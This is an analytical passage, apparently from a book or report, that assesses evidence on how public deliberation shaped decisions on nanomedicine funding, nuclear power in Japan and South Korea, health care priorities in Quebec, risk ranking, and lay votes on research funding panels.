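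A consulting firm ran a series of public workshops. Researchers, clinicians and companies had already helped draw up a list of six possible uses of nanotechnology in medicine, and the lay participants discussed the benefits and drawbacks of each. Richard Jones, who advised the council and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, summarizes the results in Soft Machines' *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008). Participants ranked prevention and early diagnosis first, and better-targeted drugs for serious diseases second. They had the most misgivings about "theranostics", automatic devices that would diagnose a disease inside the body and treat it without anyone first deciding to.

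They objected to such a device mainly because they would lose control over their own health, not because it might be dangerous. They accepted that new technologies carry risks, and thought that too much caution could make the field stagnate. They also wanted publicly funded research to bring public benefits, although most did not mind companies taking part. In a scoring exercise, this would amount to giving heavy weight to personal control, a criterion that a committee of engineers might well have left out.

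The council's call for proposals closely matched the public's ranking, covering diagnostics and targeted drug delivery but not theranostics. Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, reported that the council had turned down a line of research largely because of public objections, in what was thought to be the first such case.

The council objected to this account in a letter to Times Higher Education, writing that the dialogue had contributed to the choice "alongside advice from the research and user communities". Theranostics lost priority in this one call, but the council had not judged it worthless, and scientists could still apply for money for any kind of nanotechnology through the usual channels.

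It is hard to say how much the public influenced the decision. The funding call covered diagnosis and treatment, the two functions of a theranostic device, but left out devices that combine them. The omission looks like a response to the worry about control, but a combined device is also harder to build, and the expert advisers could have set it aside for that reason. To distinguish these explanations, the council would have had to record the experts' ranking before they saw the public's. If the experts had initially ranked theranostics near the top, its absence from the final call would be strong evidence of public influence.

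Jones gives the participants' final ranking but not their initial views, so it is also unclear whether the workshops changed anyone's mind or only brought out what people already felt. The public chose from a list that others had written, which Jones sees as an advantage because earlier exercises on nanotechnology in general had often led to bland recommendations that no official could act on. He is probably right that a narrow question made the answer more useful. But it also meant that nobody could propose spending the money on something other than nanotechnology.

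Two years later, *Nanotechnologies* (2010), a British evidence summary, cited the funding program to show how public dialogue "might be used to steer research priorities". Jones had gone further, suggesting that listening to the public might improve decisions in applied fields like medicine, though he said this still needed testing. The council also promised to tell applicants and reviewers about the participants' concerns, so those concerns could affect which projects were funded within the two chosen areas.

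## Public deliberation on nuclear power in Japan and South Korea

Japan in 2012 and South Korea in 2017 held deliberative polls on nuclear power when their governments were about to make decisions about it. Britain's trial of Deliberative Mapping on radioactive waste, by contrast, had only tested a method. Many people already had firm opinions about nuclear power, which was not the case with nanotechnology. The Japanese participants moved toward closing every reactor in the country, while the South Koreans voted to finish building two new ones.

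### Japan's three options

Before the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, Japan had 54 operating reactors and planned to build at least 14 more by 2030. By August 2012 only two were running. The government, then led by the Democratic Party of Japan, offered the public three options for nuclear power's share of the country's electricity in 2030: zero, 15 percent, or 20 to 25 percent. The share before the accident was 26 percent, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations*, so even the highest option meant a small cut.

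A team led by Yasunori Sone, a political scientist at Keio University, ran the poll. In July it surveyed 6,849 randomly chosen voters by telephone, and 285 of them came to Tokyo on the first weekend of August after receiving a 46-page booklet. They spent Saturday afternoon on energy in general and Sunday morning on the three options. In each session they talked in groups of about 15 and then questioned four experts.

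Participants rated each option from 0 to 10. Sone's team counted an option as a participant's choice if that participant rated it highest and gave it at least 6. On this measure, support for zero nuclear power rose from 32.6 percent in the telephone survey to 41.1 percent on arrival in Tokyo and 46.7 percent at the end, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*. Support for the 15 percent option fell from 16.8 to 15.4 percent, and support for the option with the most nuclear power stayed at 13 percent.

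More than half of the rise therefore came before the discussions began. Participants had the booklet to read in those weeks, but Japan was also seeing some of its largest protests in years. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White 2015) cites organizers' estimates of about 100,000 people outside the prime minister's office every Friday. Because the poll had no comparison group, the booklet's contribution to the rise is unknown.

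The average rating of the zero option was 6.92 on the telephone and 6.9 on arrival in Tokyo, then rose to 7.31 during the weekend. By the time they arrived, more people clearly preferred the zero option to the other two, even though its average rating had not risen. The totals for the other options stayed steady, but many people switched between options. Of the 44 people who finally chose 15 percent, only half had chosen it the day before.

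Officials had expected discussion to increase support for the middle option, because participants would learn that closing all the reactors could slow economic growth, raise electricity bills and increase carbon emissions. One senior official predicted that "opinions will converge on 15 percent". This expectation followed the deficit model and, as in earlier cases, proved wrong.

### Distrust of the specialists

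The share of participants who named safety as the most important consideration rose from 68 to 81 percent, and its average importance rose from 8.88 to 9.27 out of 10. The average importance of a stable energy supply rose by the same amount, from 7.66 to 8.05, while that of preventing global warming fell from 7.10 to 6.80 and that of cost hardly changed. Greater concern for safety therefore only partly explains the vote, since greater concern for supply should have increased support for nuclear power.

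These ratings are evidence that participants changed how much weight they gave to different considerations, but not that they changed their assessment of the risk. Sone thought that many participants were still not convinced that nuclear plants were safe, but this could be true both of people who already had doubts and of people who developed them during the deliberation.

*Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) calls the situation "anomie": participants could find no authority they trusted on the key points, not even among nuclear specialists. Their questions to the experts support this description. About a third of the 51 questions went beyond requests for technical information, and several groups asked whether an official claim was "really" true. One such claim was the cost of nuclear electricity. The booklet gave it as 9 yen or more per kilowatt-hour, well above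 the earlier official estimate of 5.9 yen, and set no upper limit because nobody knew how much Fukushima would finally cost. A nuclear engineer defended the new figure as the most accurate available, while a historian of nuclear power told the audience not to trust it. Both accepted that the figure was uncertain, but lay participants had little basis for judging it other than who was speaking.

At least seven of the 20 groups also challenged the options themselves. They asked why nuclear power was still on the list after Fukushima, why the target year was 2030, and why nobody had offered a share below 10 percent. The moderators often combined these questions with technical ones, and the experts answered the technical part. Two experts who had helped draft the options encouraged participants to propose their own, and one regretted leaving out a single-digit share. But this came in the last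 session, and the final questionnaire had the same three options as the first.

*Trust gaps in energy transitions* (Mah, Cheung and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes distrust of the information from distrust of people's motives and of their competence. It concludes that deliberation may not make a policy more legitimate when such distrust is widespread. Sone co-wrote the paper, so this is partly an organizer's judgment of his own event. Distrust may not have caused the vote for zero nuclear power. To show that it did, an analyst would at least have to compare how trusting and distrustful participants changed their answers.

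### A phase-out that lasted three months

The poll was part of a national debate that also included public hearings and a call for public comments. The government received 89,124 comments, nearly 90 percent of them in favor of a phase-out. White attributes the number mainly to a campaign by e-shift, a network of anti-nuclear groups, so the comments are weak evidence of what the public as a whole thought, which the poll was meant to measure.

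A review panel that included Sone concluded that at least half of citizens wanted a society without nuclear power. It reached a majority of 54.1 percent by adding the 46.7 percent who chose the zero option to the 7.4 percent who preferred the 15 percent option for 2030 but rejected nuclear power in the longer run. That majority is within ordinary sampling error of half for a sample of 285, and the participants were volunteers.

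On September 14 the government announced a strategy to make it possible to do without nuclear power "in the 2030s", which people took to mean by 2039. Kenichi Shimomura, an official who helped draft the strategy, told White that without the national debate and the protests, the government would have chosen 15 percent. But he was judging the combined effect of the poll, the hearings, the comments and the street protests, and a member of parliament whom White interviewed found it very hard to say whether the official debate or the protests had mattered more.

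Accounts differ on what the cabinet did next. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* reports that it decided in line with the strategy. White quotes the decision, which only promised to take the strategy into account while "constantly reviewing and reexamining policies with flexibility". White is right that this wording allowed the cabinet to depart from the strategy. Before the decision, industry and the US government had objected, as had Aomori, the prefecture that stored much of the country's spent fuel and was threatening to send it back to the power stations.

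In December 2012 the Democratic Party of Japan lost a general election in which nuclear power was not the deciding issue, although exit polls still showed a majority for a phase-out. The new government, led by the Liberal Democratic Party, started its own review from the pre-Fukushima energy plan and gave its advisers no documents from the national debate. Its April 2014 plan called nuclear power "an important base-load power source" and promised to reduce dependence on it as far as possible, but gave no figure.

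### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction near the southeastern city of Ulsan. The project was 28.8 percent complete, or 10.4 percent counting only construction, and had already cost about $1.4 billion, according to The Diplomat. Almost four million people lived within 30 kilometers of the plant, and a magnitude 5.8 earthquake had struck nearby the year before. Moon suspended the work and promised to follow the decision of a panel of citizens.

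According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, a committee surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. It chose 500 of these at random, balancing them by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. They had a month of reading and online lectures, then met for three days in October, and 471 stayed to the end.

The committee wrote two chapters of the 70-page briefing book, and the opposing sides wrote one each. Half the copies had the two sides' chapters in reverse order, so that neither side always came first. Nuclear experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed the rest of the arguments.

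The side that wanted to finish the reactors thought the committee was treating it unfairly. Its delegation (2017) protested that the committee had asked the government to stop state research institutes and the reactor operator from helping that side make its case. Four days later the Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained about the briefing book. Its side had disputed 19 points in the opponents' chapter, and the opponents had corrected two and added a note to five. The opponents could reply that the industry had far more money and staff. The supporters of construction won despite any harm these decisions did to their case.

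The panel voted 59.5 to 40.5 percent to finish the reactors. The head of the committee told Jung that support had grown during the process, especially among people in their twenties and thirties (*Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). However, 53.2 percent wanted to reduce nuclear power in general, while 35.5 percent wanted to keep it at the current level and 9.7 percent wanted more.

Some commentators found this contradictory, but a country can complete two reactors and then build no more. The totals also do not show that most participants wanted both to finish the reactors and to scale back nuclear power, although The Diplomat and a critical essay, The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, report this. If everyone who voted to abandon the reactors also wanted less nuclear power, only about 13 percent of the panel held both views.

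Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, suggests that participants wanted less nuclear power but chose completing the reactors because renewable energy could not replace nuclear power immediately. This may well be true of those who supported both completion and less nuclear power, but it explains less about the rest of the majority, who may simply have wanted the reactors.

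Moon accepted both answers, letting construction resume and keeping his policy of allowing no further reactors. That policy did not last. In January 2026 the government published an opinion poll in which 70 percent wanted construction of new reactors to go ahead as planned, and Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey* described two of them as likely to proceed. This time the ministry relied on a survey without any deliberation.

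### Who changed sides

Much of the change in opinion in South Korea came from participants who had been undecided. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019) report in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* that about 130 participants were undecided before the three-day meeting and about 13 afterwards. Isozaki reports that most of those undecided at the start ended up in favor of completion.

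*How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (Kim, Kim and Yim, 2020) examined which characteristics predicted who would change position. Education, age and political ideology were related to moving toward completion. Education, ideology, income, gender and the amount a person had learned were related to moving toward abandonment. In both analyses, the people who moved include some who had been undecided, so not all of them switched sides.

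The most interesting Korean result is that participants who learned more became more divided along ideological lines. In the American nanotechnology forum, by contrast, knowledge did not predict opinions, perhaps because brain implants had not become a party issue. The Korean result is still a correlation. People who learned more may also have been more interested in politics, and that interest alone could have divided them.

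Participants' ratings of how important each criterion was changed much less than their votes. Kim, Lee and Ngumo compared ratings from just before and just after the three-day meeting and found a significant change only for effects on regional and national industry. People who cared most about supply and cost tended to vote for completion, and people who cared most about safety and the environment tended to vote against it. The comparison leaves out the earlier month of reading, when the ratings could have changed more. The average rating for safety was also 6.7 on a seven-point scale after the meeting, which left little room for a further increase.

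During the South Korean meeting itself, the clearest change was in participants' policy choice. In Japan, both the policy choice and the weight participants gave to safety changed. Neither set of results shows that participants revised their estimates of how likely an accident was. An official of the Korean Nuclear Society claimed that accurate information had eased participants' worries, but he was speaking for the winning side. When participants chose measures to accompany construction, stricter safety was the most popular, with 33.1 percent, so they were evidently still worried.

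### Did the last speaker sway the answers?

The final survey also asked participants to say in their own words what the government should do if it finished the reactors, and what it should do if it abandoned them. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, sorted the answers by keyword and found 189 that concerned local people, companies or land. Only nuclear power (485) and renewable energy (268) came up more often.

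This surprised Kim and Yim because the relocation and compensation of residents had hardly come up before. They found only one sentence on the subject, about five seconds long, in all the briefing materials and lectures. They then watched a video of the opponents' closing presentation, given just before the survey. The speaker described families near the Wolseong nuclear plant who had spent years in a protest camp asking to move away, and poor subcontracted workers who had to accept exposure to radiation. Kim and Yim conclude that participants showed recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what one heard last.

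The details fit this explanation only partly. Participants mentioned compensation for residents 90 times, but 71 of those mentions concerned what to do if the government abandoned the reactors. Someone moved by a speech about the harm reactors do would more naturally ask for compensation if construction resumed. Local people had expected jobs and payments from the project, so participants could have worked out for themselves that residents would lose money if it were canceled. The 39 requests for measures to protect residents if construction resumed fit the explanation better.

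The speaker's side lost the vote by 19 points. The speech may have narrowed the gap, but Kim and Yim did not test its effect on the vote. Even if it did affect the written answers, that would not necessarily be bias, since listeners may adopt a late point because it is a good one. To find out whether order matters, the organizers could have let half of the small groups, chosen at random, hear the other side last, a precaution they had already taken with the briefing book.

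### Why the votes went in opposite directions

| | Japan, 2012 | South Korea, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much nuclear power in 2030? | Finish or abandon two reactors? |
| Reactors running | 2 | 24 |
| Participants | 285 | 471 |
| Time together | A weekend | Three days, after a month of study |
| Who made the case | Experts chosen by the organizers | Teams from the two opposing sides |
| Main result | 46.7% for zero | 59.5% for finishing |

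The panels were asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. A vote for zero in Japan was a vote to end nuclear power, whereas South Korea's existing reactors would keep running whichever way the panel voted, so people there could choose completion without endorsing nuclear power for the long term. The two panels were closer on long-term policy. *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy* (Matsui, 2020) reports that the Korean deliberation also strengthened support for a phase-out. But the 53.2 percent of the Korean panel who wanted less nuclear power did not necessarily want what the Japanese majority wanted, since all three Japanese options were reductions.

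Huang, Chen and Park (2021), in *Democratic innovations as a party tool*, argue from interviews in South Korea and Taiwan that ruling parties use deliberative polls and referendums for their own purposes, by deciding what people may discuss and how to interpret the answers. The Japanese and South Korean polls support part of this argument, because the governments chose the questions, but they are poor examples of control over the result. Japanese officials had expected the 15 percent option to win and Moon had promised to scrap the reactors, and participants in both polls favored a different outcome.

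South Koreans also stood to lose the partly built reactors. The Dissolve attributes support for finishing them to the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing a project because of money nobody can get back. Some participants may have reasoned that way, but there was also a sound argument for finishing. Completing a partly built reactor costs less than starting a new one, and the relevant comparison is between the remaining cost and the cost of the alternatives. The surveys cannot distinguish between the two kinds of reasoning. It is also unclear whether participants would have felt the same about a project described as 10.4 percent complete.

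Japan's circumstances plausibly explain the Japanese result, but they better explain why participants started out wary than why they became warier over a weekend. The Fukushima disaster had happened in their own country 17 months earlier, and the cleanup would take decades. Japan was also already using almost no nuclear power, which must have made the zero option easier to imagine, while South Korea got about a third of its electricity from its reactors.

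Differences in trust are harder to establish. South Koreans also had reasons to distrust the industry, which had covered up a power failure at one plant and used parts with falsified safety documents. Researchers have studied distrust closely in the Japanese poll, but that does not show there was less of it in South Korea. Comparing the two would require asking the same questions in both countries.

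The way participants heard the evidence may also have mattered. Matsui writes that stakeholders had no involvement in the Japanese poll, but White lists representatives of campaign groups among the experts, so not all the speakers were neutral scholars. The poll did not have two organized sides, each responsible for its own case. Experts had about two minutes for an answer, and the program left no time for follow-up questions. In South Korea, the two sides could rebut each other's answers and then respond to the rebuttals.

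According to The Dissolve, the opponents of construction used this opportunity badly. They talked about energy policy abroad and benefits in the distant future, while the other side talked about people whose livelihoods depended on the project. One participant who agreed with the opponents found one of their experts too aggressive. A phase-out supporter who was disappointed by the vote wrote the essay, and a few remarks cannot show what influenced 471 people. Because the two countries differed in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed.

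### Wolseong and the people who stayed away

In 2020 the Wolseong nuclear plant in Gyeongju was running out of storage for spent fuel, and three of its reactors faced a shutdown in 2022. A government review committee asked 145 local residents whether to build more storage. After deliberating, 81.4 percent said yes, so the reactors could keep running, Moon Chaeseok reported in *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown*.

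Anti-nuclear groups called the process hasty and invalid because it had excluded the citizens of nearby Ulsan. According to Asia Economy's *Review Committee*, the committee replied that it had written to civic groups in Ulsan that spring and that they had boycotted the entire process. Both statements can be true, since inviting groups to talks does not give a city's residents a vote. The committee accepted that the people of Ulsan were stakeholders and said it still needed to hear from them in some form.

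A few more opponents on the panel would not have changed the result, since about 118 residents voted yes and a tie would have required some 91 more opponents. The boycott could have done more damage to the discussion before the vote. When the groups best prepared to argue against a project stay away, residents may never hear the strongest objections, and an observer cannot tell whether a large majority formed because the case for the project was good or because the case against it was missing. It also matters who counts as local, because people who live beside a plant are more likely to depend on it for work than people in the next city, who would share the danger.

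The opponents of Shin-Kori 5 and 6 had also been unhappy with the procedure but took part. One activist told The Dissolve that they had expected the government to use the panel to justify stopping construction. The opponents lost, and many environmental groups then said they respected the decision. A group that expects to lose may therefore choose to stay away, because taking part makes the result harder to dispute.

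## Studies that compare expert, lay and mixed groups

None of the exercises so far had a comparison group of experts who made the same decision without lay participants. Such comparisons are rare because researchers have trouble finding enough separate decision processes, according to the National Academies. The best exception is a Canadian trial about health care priorities. Other researchers have compared how experts and lay people rank familiar dangers, or counted how often lay votes changed a research proposal's score.

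### A randomized trial in Quebec

Abitibi-Témiscamingue is a mining and logging region of Quebec with about 145,000 people and six local health centers. In 2010 and 2011 the regional health authority required each center to choose priorities for preventing and treating chronic diseases such as diabetes. The choices went into the centers' financial contracts with the authority.

The centers chose from a menu of 37 quality indicators, which are measurable signs of good care, such as how easily people can get an appointment. In *Target for improvement*, Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2011) describe building the menu from 1,489 indicators in earlier work, 801 of which met their criteria. Five experts then shortened the list by judging which indicators were relevant and which ones existing information systems could measure. Patients and professionals who tested the result prompted two additions.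 Experts had therefore largely set the options before the trial began.

Next, 83 local people, most of them with a chronic illness, attended a one-day meeting at their own center. They described their experience of care, heard about local services and voted individually for five indicators each. After the vote, the researchers randomly assigned three centers to involve patients and three to work without them. At the first three, the professionals received the results of the patients' vote and spent two days choosing priorities with five or six of the patients. At the other three, the professionals spent two days choosing priorities on their own, without seeing the results.

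To measure agreement, Boivin and colleagues ranked the 37 indicators by the share of patients who had picked each one, ranked them again by the share of professionals, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of indicators and d is the difference between an indicator's places on the two lists. If the lists are identical, every d is zero and ρ is 1. If the lists are unrelated, ρ is about 0.

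| Agreement between patients and professionals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Centers that involved patients | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Centers that did not | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.27 means that an indicator's rank on the patients' list typically differed from its rank on the professionals' list by about 13 places. At 0.69 the typical difference is about 8 places, so patients and professionals had moved much closer without fully agreeing. The correlation more than doubled, but Boivin and colleagues call this a 41 percent increase, a figure that is actually the difference in percentage points between the two changes (0.42 and 0.01).

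Some of that rise was almost guaranteed, because people who have just spent two days agreeing on a list will probably pick similar things when asked individually, and at the other centers patients and professionals never met. The professionals' own choices are better evidence that the patients made a difference. Patients had ranked timely appointments with a primary care provider second. No professional at the centers where the two groups never met chose this as a final priority, while professionals who met with patients moved toward it.

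The groups with patients also gave more importance to helping people manage their own illness, involving patients in treatment decisions and building links with community organizations. Professionals on their own preferred to reduce emergency room visits, improve collaboration between health organizations and raise the technical quality of treatment for single diseases.

The patients also moved toward the professionals' views. Many had at first wanted more respect and empathy from staff, but when the professionals showed little interest in this, the patients shifted toward support for self-care, which the professionals favored. Both groups had liked some of the winning priorities from the start, including the links with community organizations. The meetings seem to have revealed this agreement as well as given the patients' wishes more influence.

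Involving patients cost $9,427 per center, which made the process 17 percent more expensive. Groups with patients also took 10 percent longer to agree. Professionals in both kinds of center were about equally willing to use the indicators they had chosen.

### How far to trust the trial

There are only 20 ways to divide six centers into two groups of three, so even the most lopsided result possible would occur by chance in one division out of 20. Boivin and colleagues report odds of less than one in 100, but that figure depends on a statistical model of the individual answers. The effect is probably real, because it was large and the professionals moved toward what the patients had asked for, but its exact size is uncertain.

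The trial also can't show whether the patients had to be present, because it had no centers where professionals saw the patients' vote without meeting any patients.

Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014) studied video recordings of 14 one-day meetings to find out why lay participants had more influence at some points than at others. The researchers attribute the differences to credibility, legitimacy and power. Lay participants gained credibility from their experience as patients and caregivers, from the preparation day and from data about their own community. They gained legitimacy because they had been recruited as a balanced group, whose members could draw on each other's experience as well as their own. Small-group discussion, careful moderation and the wider vote helped reduce the professionals' advantage in power.

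These explanations are plausible, but the trial used all the measures together, so the recordings cannot show which were necessary. Many committees use hardly any of them. Often one or two patients sit without preparation on a committee chaired by a professional, and the trial provides no evidence that this works.

The patients who joined the professionals were also better educated than those who only voted. Of the 17 in the joint meetings, 59 percent had been to college or university, compared with 42 percent of all 83 patients. None of the 17 had only a primary education, compared with 15 percent of the 83. People who find professionals intimidating may therefore have had little part in the discussions that mattered most.

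The more important limit for new technologies is that the trial dealt with local clinics, which patients know from experience. A patient who has waited weeks for an appointment knows something about a clinic that its managers may not. Five of the 17 had no chronic illness, but they had presumably used local clinics too. By contrast, no resident of Cambridge in 1976 had experience of living with recombinant DNA. The trial also measured priorities, so it provides no evidence on whether lay participants change experts' estimates of how likely or how bad a harm is. It did not test whether care improved afterwards.

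### The Carnegie Mellon method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed a method for ranking dangers directly. It grew out of a problem at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which has to compare very different risks and concluded in 1987 that it had too often considered them one at a time and in response to political pressure. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, add that earlier ranking exercises had described risks in inconsistent ways, and that nobody had checked whether a second group would produce the same ranking. Their method and its later versions work roughly like this:

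1. Experts decide which risks to compare and which attributes matter, such as deaths per year, the worst possible single accident and how well scientists understand the danger. They describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same layout.
2. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks.
3. Each participant ranks the attributes by importance, and the researchers use this to calculate a second ranking of the risks.
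4. Participants compare their two rankings and may revise the first.
5. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
6. Each participant makes a final individual ranking, which may differ from the group's.

The second, calculated ranking helps people notice inconsistencies. Someone may believe that deaths matter most but put a frightening danger that kills almost nobody at the top of the list. After seeing the calculated ranking, that person can move the danger down or decide that fear deserves more weight.

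Experts make all the estimates on the sheets, and participants decide only how much each kind of harm should count. The method can therefore record a change in weights or priorities, but it has no step for revising an expert's risk assessment. In Deliberative Mapping, by contrast, citizens also score how well each option would perform.

Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to students at an imaginary middle school. Participants' own rankings were reasonably consistent with those calculated from the risks' attributes, and participants were satisfied with the process. Individuals and groups also ranked the risks similarly even when they disagreed about which attributes were most important. This can happen when one risk is worse than another in nearly every respect, because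 people with different values will still rank it higher.

Willis, DeKay and colleagues later asked 23 lay people to rank ten hazards in an imaginary county in the American Midwest, using 20 attributes that covered damage to nature as well as to people (*Ecological Risk Ranking*, 2004). Other researchers repeated the exercise in China with five groups of eight or nine people (*Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks*, 2010). The table shows the average correlation between pairs of participants' rankings in the two American studies.

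| Participants | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 218 risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 23 lay people | 0.39 | 0.87 |

At the start, the lay people disagreed among themselves more than the managers did, but by the end the two groups had about the same level of internal disagreement. The table cannot show whether lay people and managers agreed with each other, because one group ranked dangers at a school and the other ranked dangers in a county. Neither study put experts and lay people in the same group.

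Participants' final rankings also followed the group's list more closely than their own first lists. Among the 23 lay people, a difference of one place on the group's list went with a difference of 0.84 places in a member's final ranking, compared with 0.17 for one place on the member's own first list. The figures for the managers were 0.65 and 0.29. Either good arguments or a wish to fit in could have produced this pattern. Participants in both studies rated their groups at about 5 out of 6 for considering different views and encouraging everyone to speak. These ratings are reassuring, but people may not notice when they go along with a group.

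### Food hazards and homeland security

Siegrist, Hübner and Hartmann (2018), in *Risk Prioritization in the Food Domain Using Deliberative and Survey Methods*, compared how experts and lay people ranked 28 hazards connected with food and everyday items. Participants read detailed descriptions, ranked the hazards, discussed their group's average ranking, and then ranked the hazards again. Experts and lay people differed significantly on 18 of the 28 hazards, and the rankings after the discussion closely resembled those before it.

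A second group of lay people ranked the hazards in a survey without receiving any descriptions, and their ranking was much like that of the lay people who had read the material. Trust and confidence were important predictors of how lay people ranked the hazards, which may be why the descriptions made so little difference. Siegrist and colleagues conclude that agencies setting priorities should consider lay rankings as well as scientific risk assessments.

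The small effect of discussion may be consistent with the Carnegie Mellon results, where participants' rankings became much more alike, because people can move toward each other without changing their group's average. Suppose three people rank a hazard second, fifth and eighth, then rank it fourth, fifth and sixth after talking. They now agree much more closely, but the average is still fifth, so a comparison of group averages would show no change.

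Researchers have also used the Carnegie Mellon method for homeland security. In 2012, 26 people in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica, California, ranked ten hazards to the United States. They put pandemic influenza, hurricanes and earthquakes at the top, and anthrax attacks and cyberattacks at the bottom. By contrast, four of the six main threats and trends in the Department of Homeland Security's own strategic review concerned terrorism, and only one concerned natural disasters.

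Participants disagreed most about terrorists setting off a nuclear bomb, which the three groups ranked first, third and sixth. Some argued that only a government had ever used nuclear weapons, and only in war. Others thought that weapons always spread and that an attack was bound to happen eventually. The experts' estimates on the summary sheets were less certain for this hazard than for any other, and the range was so wide that participants had to judge the likelihood themselves, even though the method is supposed to leave that to the experts.

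*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares deliberative rankings of homeland security risks with a nationally representative survey meant to capture people's quick, intuitive reactions. The deliberative rankings appeared better informed and showed less evidence of bias. The food study found the opposite, possibly because most people already have views about what they eat, while few have had to compare risks such as an anthrax attack and an oil spill.

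However, participants who have just read a table of expected deaths will naturally rank risks more as the table does, so "better informed" partly means closer to the experts' figures. In the 2012 workshops, the average final ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with a ranking by expected deaths alone. Workshops are also much smaller than national surveys. With only 26 participants, researchers can detect only a large bias, so finding fewer biases does not establish that there were fewer.

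### Why the trial and the ranking studies differ

A meeting between patients and professionals in Quebec changed priorities considerably, while discussion in the food study hardly changed the rankings. Both results can be right because the participants were doing different things.

The health centers had to agree on a list of priorities for a contract. A priority that only one side wanted had little chance of making the list, so everyone had a reason to look for priorities the others could accept. In the food study, participants could listen to the discussion and keep their own rankings, because nothing depended on whether the group agreed.

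The Quebec professionals also heard from people who had used their services and saw a vote that differed from their own. A lay person who discusses food hazards with other lay people may hear little new. Judgments about familiar hazards probably also change less than judgments about a subject like nanotechnology, on which many of the American panelists had no opinion at first.

It is less clear whether the professionals in Quebec had changed their minds or were only willing to compromise. They recorded their final choices individually, and many did not return to their old priorities, although they were free to. But the group had just produced a joint list, and some may have repeated it out of loyalty. The researchers could have tested this by asking everyone again six months later, or by having some mixed groups discuss the indicators without having to agree. If professionals in those groups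 had moved just as far, compromise could not explain the change.

### Lay votes on research funding

Some research funders include lay people on the panels that score proposals. Experts and lay people on these panels contribute to real funding decisions together, so the panels are a useful test of whether sharing a decision is enough to give lay participants influence. In the largest study of their votes, lay members had a small effect.

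In 1995 the US Department of Defense gave 85 breast cancer survivors a vote, alongside 638 scientists, on the panels that review proposals for the breast cancer research it funds. Andejeski, Bisceglio and colleagues (2002), in *Quantitative Impact of Including Consumers in the Scientific Review*, worked out what score each of 2,190 proposals would have received without the survivors' votes. The votes left the scores of 76.2 percent of proposals unchanged, improved those of 15.2 percent and worsened those of 8.6 percent. All but 13 of the changes were a tenth of a point, on a scale from 1.0 (outstanding) to 5.0 (acceptable). A change that small can decide whether a proposal is funded only if the proposal is close to the cutoff.

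One reason is that survivors and scientists mostly voted alike. Another is that survivors made up about 12 percent of the voters, so if they all scored a proposal half a point better than the scientists did, the average would improve by only 0.06. Equal voting rights therefore don't guarantee lay members much influence on the average score when there are few of them. The British charity Cancer Research UK also gives its lay members equal scoring rights but has only two on each panel, according to *The value of the patient and public contribution*.

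However, counting votes does not show whether participants persuaded one another. If a survivor said that patients would never tolerate a proposed treatment, and the scientists then scored the proposal lower, her influence would still affect the result after her vote was removed. The scientists could equally have persuaded the survivors, which would help explain why the two groups voted alike.

Another American funder, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, recorded scores before and after discussion. In its first round, in 2012, scientists alone reviewed 480 applications. The best third went on to a second stage, where patients and other interested people, such as nurses and caregivers, joined the scientists. *Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review* (Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues, 2014) reports that only 13 of the 25 applications with the best final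 scores had been in the scientists' top 25 at the first stage.

The systematic review *Peer review of health research funding proposals* treats this as a sign that the patients and other stakeholders influenced funding. They may have, but the second stage also brought in new scientists and added a face-to-face discussion, and either could have changed the order. Scientists often disagree about proposals. The same review describes a Canadian competition in which a committee of 11 researchers and a separate system of two reviewers per proposal judged the same 32 proposals. Their agreement about which to fund was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A second stage with only new scientists might therefore also have replaced many of the top 25.

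Later rounds provide better evidence, though still only correlational. In *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, Forsythe, Frank and colleagues analyzed 1,312 applications from 2013 to 2015. The scientists' early ratings of technical merit best predicted every group's final scores, including the patients'. But applications were also more likely to be funded if patients and stakeholders had rated them highly for their potential to improve care. For more than half of the applications, each type of reviewer changed its overall scores during the discussion, and the three types then agreed more closely. On technical questions, the lay reviewers seem to have influenced the scientists less than the scientists influenced them.

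Some funders have lay people review proposals separately from experts. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a committee of community members took an intensive course and then re-reviewed proposals that experts had already judged. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that, as a result, nine projects received funding that the usual process would have turned down. This is the clearest case of lay reviewers changing which projects were funded, but the number of projects alone does not show whether the money was better spent.

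The National Multiple Sclerosis Society, an American charity, set up a similar committee in 2021, made up entirely of people affected by the disease. Lampe and Zackowski (2025), in *Incorporating community perspective in research funding*, explain that the charity kept the committee apart from the scientific reviewers so that its members would not feel obliged to defer to experts. Two staff scientists do lead the meetings and answer technical questions, but they have no say in the committee's verdicts. Of 116 applications that scientists had already found sound, the committee recommended 76.

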